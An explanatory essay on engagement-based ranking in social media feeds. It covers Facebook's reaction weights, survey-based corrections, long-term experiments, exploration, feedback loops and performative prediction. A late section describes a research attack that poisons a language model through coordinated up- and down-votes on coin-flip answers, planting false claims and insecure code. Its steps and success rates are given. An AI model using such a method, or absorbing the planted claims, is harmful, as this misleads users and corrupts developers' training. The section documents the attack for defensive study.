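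Facebook measured these interactions with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranker had already counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017 (Merril and Oremus (2021), *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so probably reflects a stronger feeling (Nieman Lab (2021)). But anger is a strong feeling too, and one employee warned that the weights could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

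Facebook arrived at the points through experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, according to an internal note described by KEYT, a local television station. Staff used the results to predict how much more people would post after each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected what kept people posting rather than what readers found meaningful, which helps to explain what went wrong.

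A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say shows how engagement can differ from what users want. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, together they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

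The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In August 2018 tests, time on the platform fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

People who wrote posts for a living adapted to the points. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had pushed the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts come from the parties themselves, which had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed also had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in six months. The right-wing site Breitbart lost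 46 per cent over the same period, so being partisan didn't guarantee success.

Outside data were consistent with the complaints but didn't show what caused the problem. About a year later, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported that the tracking company NewsWhip had found a rise in articles on divisive topics. But NewsWhip couldn't compare the results with a version of Facebook without the new weights, and politics had also changed that year. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

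### What engagement gets right

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended Facebook's decision to give emoji reactions five points when ranking posts. It argued that people choose these reactions less often than a like, so each one is a stronger sign of interest. People also chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which suggests that the weights promoted far more affection than anger. But that ratio is an average over all posts, and the same weights could have raised the ranking of posts that made people angry. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

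Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which engagement is a good guide. If no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, people will watch for much longer only if their interest lasts longer. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every item is worth within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed would hold the user for two items, then the loss from choosing by engagement is at most about 0.74, out of a net gain of about 4. A collection of lectures by one good teacher might come close to these conditions, but a feed that chooses from millions of videos by strangers probably doesn't.

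The Twitter audit supports the defence more than its title suggests. It measured the ranker against accounts that users had chosen for themselves, which is a demanding standard, and the ranker's selection still did slightly better. The ranker failed mainly on politics. Facebook eventually made a similar distinction. In August 2021, it announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who ran feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits.

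People can also overuse a product and still be glad that it exists. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it. At 48 unwanted minutes a day, the cost is less than 30 cents an hour, which implies that the typical unwanted hour is only slightly worse than whatever the person would have done instead. That may not hold for the 13 per cent with more than 100 such minutes a day, and the calculation depends on simplifying assumptions.

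Cutting back brought correspondingly modest gains. Paying participants to use the apps less raised their scores on an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They concentrated better and were less distracted, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

### A faulty signal and hard optimization

Some of the gap between engagement and what users want exists before a company optimizes for engagement. Watching a video compulsively produces the same record as enjoying it, and under Facebook's points system a furious comment could count as much as a grateful one. A chronological feed would collect these misleading records too, but they affect what people see only once a company uses them to choose posts. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the company optimizes for them.

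Kleinberg and colleagues show this with content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a funnier video might. If each item is worth 3 + 2p and q stays at 0.5, the user watches two items and gains 4 when p is zero. If engineers raise p to 0.5 to increase engagement, she watches three items and gains 5, so the change helps her. If they keep following the same signal and raise p to 0.8, she watches six items but gains only 3.2. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.88, where she watches nine or ten items and gains nothing.

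Twitter's chronological timeline corresponds roughly to the start of that path, because nobody selected its tweets for engagement. Compared with that timeline, ranking improved the feed slightly overall but made its political tweets worse. The audit observed only one ranker, so it can't show whether one that optimized less for engagement would have kept the improvement and avoided the damage. The time-limit experiment can't show how much of the 22 minutes came from human weakness and how much from optimization, because participants were using apps that companies had already spent years tuning, and there were no untuned versions for comparison.

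Optimizing hard for a signal can also make it less reliable. Before 2018, a long comment thread on Facebook may have been fair evidence that a post had started a worthwhile conversation. Once comments were worth 30 points in Facebook's ranking, publishers and political parties had a reason to write posts that would provoke comments, and a long thread became weaker evidence. The Twitter audit would not measure most of this effect, because posts written to rank well also appear in the chronological timeline.

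A company can respond by finding a better signal, such as survey answers or return visits, or by relying less on the one it has. Facebook took the first approach in 2018, when Zuckerberg introduced a measure called meaningful social interactions to make people's time on Facebook more valuable. Its data scientists later proposed the second approach, focusing on a part of the ranker that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to a test. According to an internal memo, however, he would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

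## Attempts to correct the engagement signal

The simplest repair would be to stop ranking by engagement, but people then use the platform less. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, these users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects these and many other results, and followed a one-day workshop for people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Some of its evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, and some only from what participants said about unnamed platforms.

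Most large platforms have therefore kept engagement in the score and tried to correct its faults.

### Asking users about single videos

A survey can reveal that someone regrets a video they watched to the end, which engagement data would miss. The app asks a question after a video in randomly selected viewing sessions. Random selection matters because a small share of users produces most likes and comments, and people can organize more of them to promote a post. Only a tiny fraction of views gets an answer, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict what each user would say about each candidate video. They add this prediction to the video's score, alongside predicted likes and watch time.

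YouTube described such a system in 2019, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using one. These systems may be less common on other platforms, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks a random sample of short-video viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions, so it can learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a yes. For example, a long predicted watch time with almost no chance of a like or a share might be a bad sign.

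Meta had previously used simple rules to infer people's interests from their behaviour. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2 per cent, so users still disagreed with more than a third of its matches. In a live test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Meta did not have to give up engagement to get these results, as total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. However, these are the company's own figures, and training a model on a survey question should improve the answers to that question whether or not people are better off.

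Meta had known about the fault for years when it described the Reels model in January 2026. In 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Facebook was predicting survey answers about the quality of comments by 2019, and about whether posts were worth people's time by 2021.

Predicting survey answers is still difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation. The wording of surveys also causes problems. Several participants said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube has used a scale on which "good" was the second-worst answer. People also respond differently when asked whether they like a post and whether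 it is good for the world, so a company's results depend partly on which question it asks. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation.

Broader survey questions avoid some of these problems, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it.

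A company can also choose its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes how Meta researchers did this with data from 18 countries. After a video, they asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, and asked others whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests. Answers to the question about returning were the best predictor of whether people came back the next day. When the researchers added a model that predicted these answers to a large social media platform's ranking system, engagement, retention and content quality improved over 14 days.

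Surveys that ask users how likely they are to return bring back some of the problem they were meant to solve, because a user who expects to lose another evening to short videos can truthfully say that she is very likely to return. The average correlation between answers about returning and answers about time well spent was 0.69 for subjects such as learning and DIY, but only 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. If a company prefers the question about returning, it therefore moves further from users' own judgement of their time for the second group of subjects than for the first.

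### Judging changes over months

Some corrections looked like mistakes at first because engagement fell. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. YouTube later lowered the scores of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a comparison group.

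Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing those aimed at clickbait and at sites full of adverts mattered most. After a month, the group viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than them.

Cunningham and colleagues say that a pre-launch test typically runs for one or two weeks. If YouTube and Facebook had relied on such tests, YouTube would probably have kept promoting the trashy videos, and Facebook would have concluded that its measures against clickbait reduced use.

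Google measured a delayed effect of this kind for the adverts next to its search results. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether seeing many poor adverts teaches people to ignore adverts altogether. An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects. People who see more adverts have more to click on today, but they may also have become less willing to click, and this second effect is small enough to be hidden by changes in the first.

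The engineers treated two groups differently for months, then showed both the same adverts. Any difference in clicking then had to come from what the groups had experienced before. To track the change as it happened, the engineers also picked a new random set of users every day and showed them the experimental adverts for that day only. These users saw the same adverts as the long-term group but had habits formed by the normal system, so comparing the two showed how far the long-term group had changed.

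Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

p(t) = p∞ − (p∞ − p₀)e⁻ᵏᵗ

Here p₀ is the initial willingness, p∞ is the level where it settles, and k is how fast users learn. In an invented example, a search page has four adverts and users click on each one in 1 per cent of searches. Google keeps only the best two, and users gradually learn that these are worth a look, so the click rate for each advert rises towards 2.2 per cent, closing half the remaining gap every month.

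| Time since the cut | Click rate per advert | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1% | 4 |
| First day | 1% | 2 |
| One month | 1.6% | 3.2 |
| Two months | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| Three months | 2.05% | 4.1 |

Anyone who stopped this test after two months would have kept the four adverts. Google's long-term studies usually ran for about three months. The people who ran the advertising system found the fault themselves, and in 2011 the company changed its advert auction to take account of an advert's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

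Three months may still be too short. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups that heard different numbers of adverts, with the top group hearing more than twice as many as the bottom one. After 21 months, the effect of extra adverts on listening was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

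Clicks can also overstate the effect of notifications, because some people who click would have opened the app anyway. A model that predicts clicks favours sending notifications to those people. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram instead chose notifications by how much they changed what people did, and as a result sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement.

In these cases, a longer horizon helped users because they could stop clicking, stop listening or leave. Companies have good reason to prevent that. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer daily users now if they were confident of having more later.

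But users may keep returning to a feed that gives them very little. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user stays away only once a visit leaves her worse off, and a retention target does not penalize the feed before then. Optimizing over a longer horizon can also reward a feed for changing what its users want.

### Leaving the correction to users

Users can try to correct a feed with buttons such as "see less like this" or settings that block a topic. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users used such controls, not counting following accounts. One platform showed that reminders or more visible buttons could increase use of these controls as much as tenfold.

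People who don't use the buttons can steer recommendations only by what they choose to watch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models how much effort this takes, building on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves. The reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm has information about how each type of user behaves, estimates the current user's type, and recommends whatever will bring the most engagement.

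Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one holds her for 5. If she always accepts both, the algorithm has no reason to show her the rewarding one. It will prefer to do so only if she accepts the tempting video with a probability f low enough that

f × 20 < 5

She therefore has to turn down tempting videos more than three-quarters of the time. Each time, she gives up something she would have mildly enjoyed, and the better recommendations come only later. Her task is harder if other users really do prefer the tempting videos, because the algorithm has to distinguish her from them.

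Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan further ahead than this can get the algorithm to serve their interests, while users with shorter horizons end up serving the algorithm's objective. Adding a signal that takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit, such as an extra click, shortens the critical horizon considerably, because the user can show that she dislikes something without refusing to watch it. These results are about a model, and they assume that the algorithm can work out users' strategies from their behaviour.

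In practice, few users make the extra click to give negative feedback, but a platform can learn from those who do. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It still trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what other users would dislike. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 per cent less common. People also abuse these signals by reporting or blocking posts to harm their opponents. Some platforms limit how much the signals count, and others have explored scoring how trustworthy each user is.

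Default settings affect many more people than optional controls do. According to a 2021 internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Massachusetts cited the document in a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, along with surveys in which young users found it overwhelming to change their notification settings. Legal pressure differs from the other corrections because a court can require a new default even if it lowers engagement. The benefit might still be modest, since an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent and had no effect on general well-being.

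### Rewarding approval across political divides

A feed can also take into account who likes a post. Suppose one post gets 90 likes from Democrats and 10 from Republicans, and another gets 40 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the first post on top, by 100 to 80, but ranking by the smaller of each post's two counts puts the second on top, by 40 to 10. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking.

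An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a related method to select the notes users write to correct misleading tweets, and its researchers found that the selected notes were more helpful. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, ranks posts this way.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Four were meant to reduce political polarization, and the fifth, which adds news, was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers measured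 polarization by asking how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they would be with friends from the other side. The table gives effects on polarization in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|
| Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |
| Raises constructive posts and lowers insulting or outraged ones | −0.042 |
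| Raises constructive posts only | Not significant |
| Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |

Together, the five rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, which would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. The change is small and only just statistically significant. Stray and colleagues had chosen ten outcomes in advance. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one such result about 40 per cent of the time. An earlier, shorter experiment on X found a reduction of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

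The evidence for selecting posts by approval across the divide is weaker. Only the fourth ranker in the table did this, and it used a language model's prediction of what both sides would value instead of their actual approval. Its effect wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that it did worse than the others.

The rankers changed engagement only slightly. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, and the researchers don't know why X was different. The changes applied only to desktop computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones. A platform that adopted such a ranker for everyone would also change what its users write and share. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the effect larger, but they couldn't test it.

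Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the ranker that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. A company that judged rankers by user satisfaction would therefore have marked the news ranker down, even though it had the largest estimated effect on polarization. Satisfaction surveys measure a user's own experience, and a user may not enjoy the posts that improve her opinion of other people.

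In this case, the pressure for change came from outside the large platforms, although Google's Jigsaw unit helped pay for two of the rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* explains that several team members are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps, where people can choose their own feeds. These will reach only the people who select them. When Twitter let users choose between its ranked and chronological feeds, 1 to 10 per cent switched away from the ranked one.

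## Feedback loops in data the system caused

A recommender can make errors even if every click shows exactly what the user wants, because it learns only from responses to the items it chose to show. If a video has no clicks, users may dislike it, or they may never have seen it. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. It can make an error persist indefinitely, even if the user does not change and the system gets no reward for changing them.

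### Two videos and one unlucky showing

Suppose half the people who see video X click on it, and the same is true of video Y. The feed starts with the same estimate for both, as though each had received one click in two showings. It shows X once, and the user doesn't click. The estimate for X falls to one click in three showings, while Y stays at one in two. The feed always picks the video with the higher estimate, so it now shows Y. People click on Y about half the time, so its estimate settles near one in two, and X may never appear again.

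The feed shows X again only if Y does badly early on. Two misses at the start are enough, because they lower Y's estimate to 1/4. If the feed keeps showing Y when the estimates are tied, the chance that Y's estimate ever falls below 1/3 is about 38 per cent. In the other 62 per cent of cases, the feed never returns to X, and collecting more data doesn't help because all of it is about Y.

Users lose nothing because the videos are equally good, and only the maker of X suffers. But if X's true appeal were 0.7, it could still miss on its first showing, and the feed would be just as likely to abandon it for good. The feed would predict Y's appeal accurately and have no data that contradicted its prediction for X.

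The usual fix is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them, even though others have higher estimates. Suppose the feed picks between X and Y at random on 10 per cent of showings. X then appears at least five times in every hundred showings on average, and its estimate moves towards the true value. The table gives average clicks per 100 showings once the estimates have settled.

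| True appeal of X | Feed stuck on Y | Feed that explores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 69 |

Exploring loses one click per 100 showings if X is the worse video and gains 19 if it is the better one. On a real platform, most untried videos are probably worse than the feed's current choices, so exploring usually loses clicks right away, and the occasional gain comes later. Some methods waste fewer showings. For example, an upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to the estimate of any item with few showings and shrinks the bonus as the item is shown more.

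### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that engagement often stays flat or falls in regular A/B tests of exploration. One reason is that the benefit takes a long time to appear. Another is that both groups of users get recommendations from the same pool of videos, so if exploration turns up a good video, the old version of the feed can recommend it too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

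Su and colleagues at Google got around this by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group of users received recommendations only from its own group of videos. One group's feed reserved some slots for new videos and videos with few positive responses. Once a video had collected enough responses, it was no longer eligible for those slots, and the researchers counted only the positive responses it received after that. On a short-video platform with billions of users, this exploration increased the number of videos that received 10,000 further positive responses within three months by 48 per cent. The number that received 10 million rose by 54 per cent, so exploration had found future hits as well as niche videos.

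A separate four-week test hid a random share of the videos from some users and tracked how many people had satisfying interactions each day, as predicted from surveys. Su and colleagues argue that exploration makes more videos discoverable, and they conclude that this improves users' long-term experience. Neither test followed the same users through both steps.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes long-running live tests on YouTube of a system that varies its recommendations according to whether a user has come to explore or to watch something familiar. Its designers chose these two intentions because earlier research had linked exploration to users' long-term experience.

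### How exposure narrows

Retraining can spread one system's errors across many users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, influenced by their taste and the item's rank in their list. The study compared recommenders trained only once with those retrained after every round.

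The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. People with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that perfect recommendations would produce. When the system was trained only once, the extra overlap was small and soon faded. With repeated training, it kept growing for every method except random recommendation, and users got no corresponding benefit. Those who got the least value from their recommendations tended to have the most extra overlap.

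One possible fix is to give more weight to choices that the system had made unlikely, as YouTube's off-policy correction does. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users better off and reduce the extra overlap. But weighting can't help video X in the earlier example, because the system no longer shows X and so has no new data about it to weight.

A feedback loop can also make it look as if people's tastes have changed when they haven't. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used a million film ratings from 6,040 people to simulate 20 rounds of recommendations with three algorithms. After each round, the simulation added the films that simulated users accepted to those users' histories. Over the rounds, the algorithms recommended increasingly popular films on average and a shrinking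 share of the catalogue.

The mix of genres in people's histories also drifted from its starting point. It drifted further for women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their histories came to resemble those of the male majority. Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the system's record of people's tastes had changed. An engineer who saw the later histories could easily mistake this for a change in the tastes themselves. However, the simulation makes acceptance depend only on a film's position in the list, so it partly assumes the influence that produces the drift. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, also describes simulations when it reports that feedback loops make popular items more popular.

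### When exposure changes interest

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption of fixed tastes. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item rises slightly when she clicks on it and falls slightly when she sees it but doesn't click. They call the process degenerate if her interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Two conditions are sufficient for this:

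- The system keeps showing the item forever.
- There is some level of interest above which her interest always has a chance of rising further, and below which it always has a chance of falling further.

Under these conditions, her interest might still return now and then. It moves away for good if the size of each step is limited and, when her interest is already extreme, the average step pushes it further out by more than some fixed amount.

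Jiang and colleagues simulated a user choosing from 100 items, with five on the screen at a time. Under four of the five algorithms they tried, all except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. The narrowing was faster under an algorithm that had perfect knowledge of the user's current interests than under two that had to learn them, so better predictions made the problem worse.

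Exploration didn't always help either. Adding a little random noise to the algorithm with perfect knowledge sped up the process, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew faster with exposure. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down. Exploration can therefore correct a system's estimates of its users while also finding the items that change those users most.

The more lasting remedy is to limit how often a user sees any item, which requires the stock of items to grow at least in proportion to time. A video platform receives new videos constantly, but the model also applies to categories of video, and new categories appear much less often. Nobody can observe interest directly, so real users may or may not fit the model. The simulated system can also change its user without an incentive to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes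 that even myopic recommenders can cause unwanted preference shifts.

### What Spotify found

Field experiments give a more mixed picture than the simulations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got suggestions based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

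Personalized suggestions increased podcast streams by 29 per cent, from a low base of about 0.08 per user. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, listening was 11.5 per cent less diverse across categories such as comedy and true crime. This comparison isn't strictly causal, because personalization also changed who started listening, but Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar drop for people who would have listened under either system. Differences between listeners were also 6 per cent greater on the researchers' measure.

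Users became more alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation but less alike in Spotify's experiment. The results are compatible because Spotify compared personalized suggestions with a popularity list, which steers people towards the same podcasts. Spotify also chose its suggestions before the experiment and didn't update them, so the experiment shows the effect of one set of personalized suggestions but doesn't test whether repeated retraining makes that effect grow.

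Personalization also affected streams from parts of the app that the experiment did not change, such as search and users' libraries. Those streams rose by 10 per cent and were about 3 per cent less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might affect people's preferences. A simpler explanation for some of the change is that people found a podcast on the home page and later continued it from their library.

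The direction of the effect varies across other field experiments. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen, Peukert and Sen in which personalization also narrowed what individuals consumed. They also cite one by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or increased it, but made consumption less diverse overall. Individual diversity can rise while overall diversity falls. If four people who each watched a different video all switch to the same two, each person goes from one video to two while the group goes from four to two. The algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity all affect the result.

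### Retraining until nothing changes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss, or error, on an example Z. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

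In other words, it is the best model for the data that it produces itself, so retraining it returns the same model.

One of their examples, adapted to a feed, shows how a model gets there. Suppose a feed predicts that football fans will click on a football video with probability 0.5 + θ, and other users with probability 0.5 − θ. The feed uses this prediction to set how prominently it shows the video, which affects the clicks. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ for fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for other users.

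If the feed starts with θ = 0 and treats everybody alike, fans click 70 per cent of the time. The retrained model predicts 70 per cent and promotes the video to fans, who now click 74 per cent of the time. After the next retraining the rate rises to 74.8 per cent, and it eventually settles at 75. The predictions are then exactly right, although the feed's own choices caused part of the difference between the groups.

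A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest error after counting its own effect on the data. In this example, it would predict that fans click 83 per cent of the time when they actually click 77 per cent of the time. Its overall error is still lowest because its predictions make both groups' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimise for this effect, because each round treats the data as given. A model trained to do so would be doing roughly what Russell described, though it would change users' behaviour rather than their tastes.

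Stability doesn't guarantee good results for the operator either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The example is purely algebraic, but a feed that carries serials can illustrate it. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be how much space the feed gives to serials, and let z be the supply of good ones. The feed's value to the operator is θz − θ²/2, so for any fixed supply the best choice is θ = z. But creators respond to the space they get, so supply becomes z = 0.75θ.

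| Version of the feed | Space for serials | Value with the supply it was trained on | Value after creators respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | n/a | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| Second retraining | 0.563 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| Third retraining | 0.422 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Each new version does better than the last with the current supply, so the company adopts it. Creators then make fewer serials, and the value falls. Retraining ends with no serials and a value of zero, even though keeping θ at 1 would have preserved a value of 0.25. To avoid this, the company would have to predict creators' response before changing the feed.

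Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining is certain to settle when the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The response is weak enough if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, γ measures how steeply the loss curves, and β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the training updates. The serial example meets this condition, with ε = 0.75 and γ = β = 1, so retraining settles, but at the worst point.

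*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of these assumptions fails. The neural networks in modern feeds generally don't have bowl-shaped losses. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people and creators can remember what earlier versions did. These results show what retraining can do, but not how often real feeds end up at a bad stable point.

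### Creators who respond to the ranking

Perdomo and colleagues' theory also covers people who deliberately adapt to a system's decisions, as creators do. Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders may change what companies such as Netflix and Amazon produce, although their simulation doesn't include producers. If creators adapt to a feed that recommends a narrow range of content, they can eventually make little else, and exploration then can't find the missing variety.

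In Google's live experiment on exploration, the gap between the two groups of videos kept widening, and Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploration group were producing more videos that later found an audience. The ranking had therefore affected the later supply of videos as well as how existing ones fared. The result doesn't show whether creators changed their subjects or style.

Evidence from publishers and political parties on Facebook suggests that creators change their style in response to ranking, but it comes mainly from the creators' own reports. An experiment could test this by applying different ranking rules to separate groups of creators and comparing what they make. The groups would also need separate audiences, or creators in both would respond to the same readers.

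### Planting false claims through votes

Developers also train language models on feedback about the models' own answers, including users' up- and down-votes. A user can ask a model for the exact output she wants to reward, which a feed's viewers usually can't do. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could use this to plant a false claim.

The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true or a false statement depending on the result. She upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. The coin flip is meant to make the model give the false statement some of the time but not always. She can't reward a statement the model never gives, and training changes little if the model already gives it every time. She can also include in the prompt the question whose answer she hopes to change, so that the model learns to associate the false statement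 with that question.

The researchers tested the attack on an open model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples, 10 per cent of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a wag, in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it chose them in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent when the attacker had added the question. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

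Honest feedback gave limited protection against poisoning. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 per cent of the time before any poisoning and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attack because it mostly concerns other subjects. Similarly, no number of clicks on Y could correct the estimate for video X.

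The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model mostly gave its original answers about invented things and financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time. The attack worked better for insecure code. With the original 2,000 examples, the model wrote code that skipped a security check in 60 per cent of open-ended answers, perhaps because it could already write such code and training only had to make it do so more often. A different training method also had a much smaller effect on false claims.

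These were laboratory tests on small open models, and companies may filter suspicious votes before training on them. To resist this attack, a filter would have to detect that many votes on an obscure subject came from the same few people, because there may be no honest votes on that subject to outweigh them.

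## When training rewards changing the user

A recommender can change its users by accident, as the simulations of feedback loops showed. If the change also raises the system's reward, training can favour the recommendations that cause it. Russell believes social media feeds already work this way. Researchers have since studied which learning systems would find this strategy and how engineers could remove the incentive for it.

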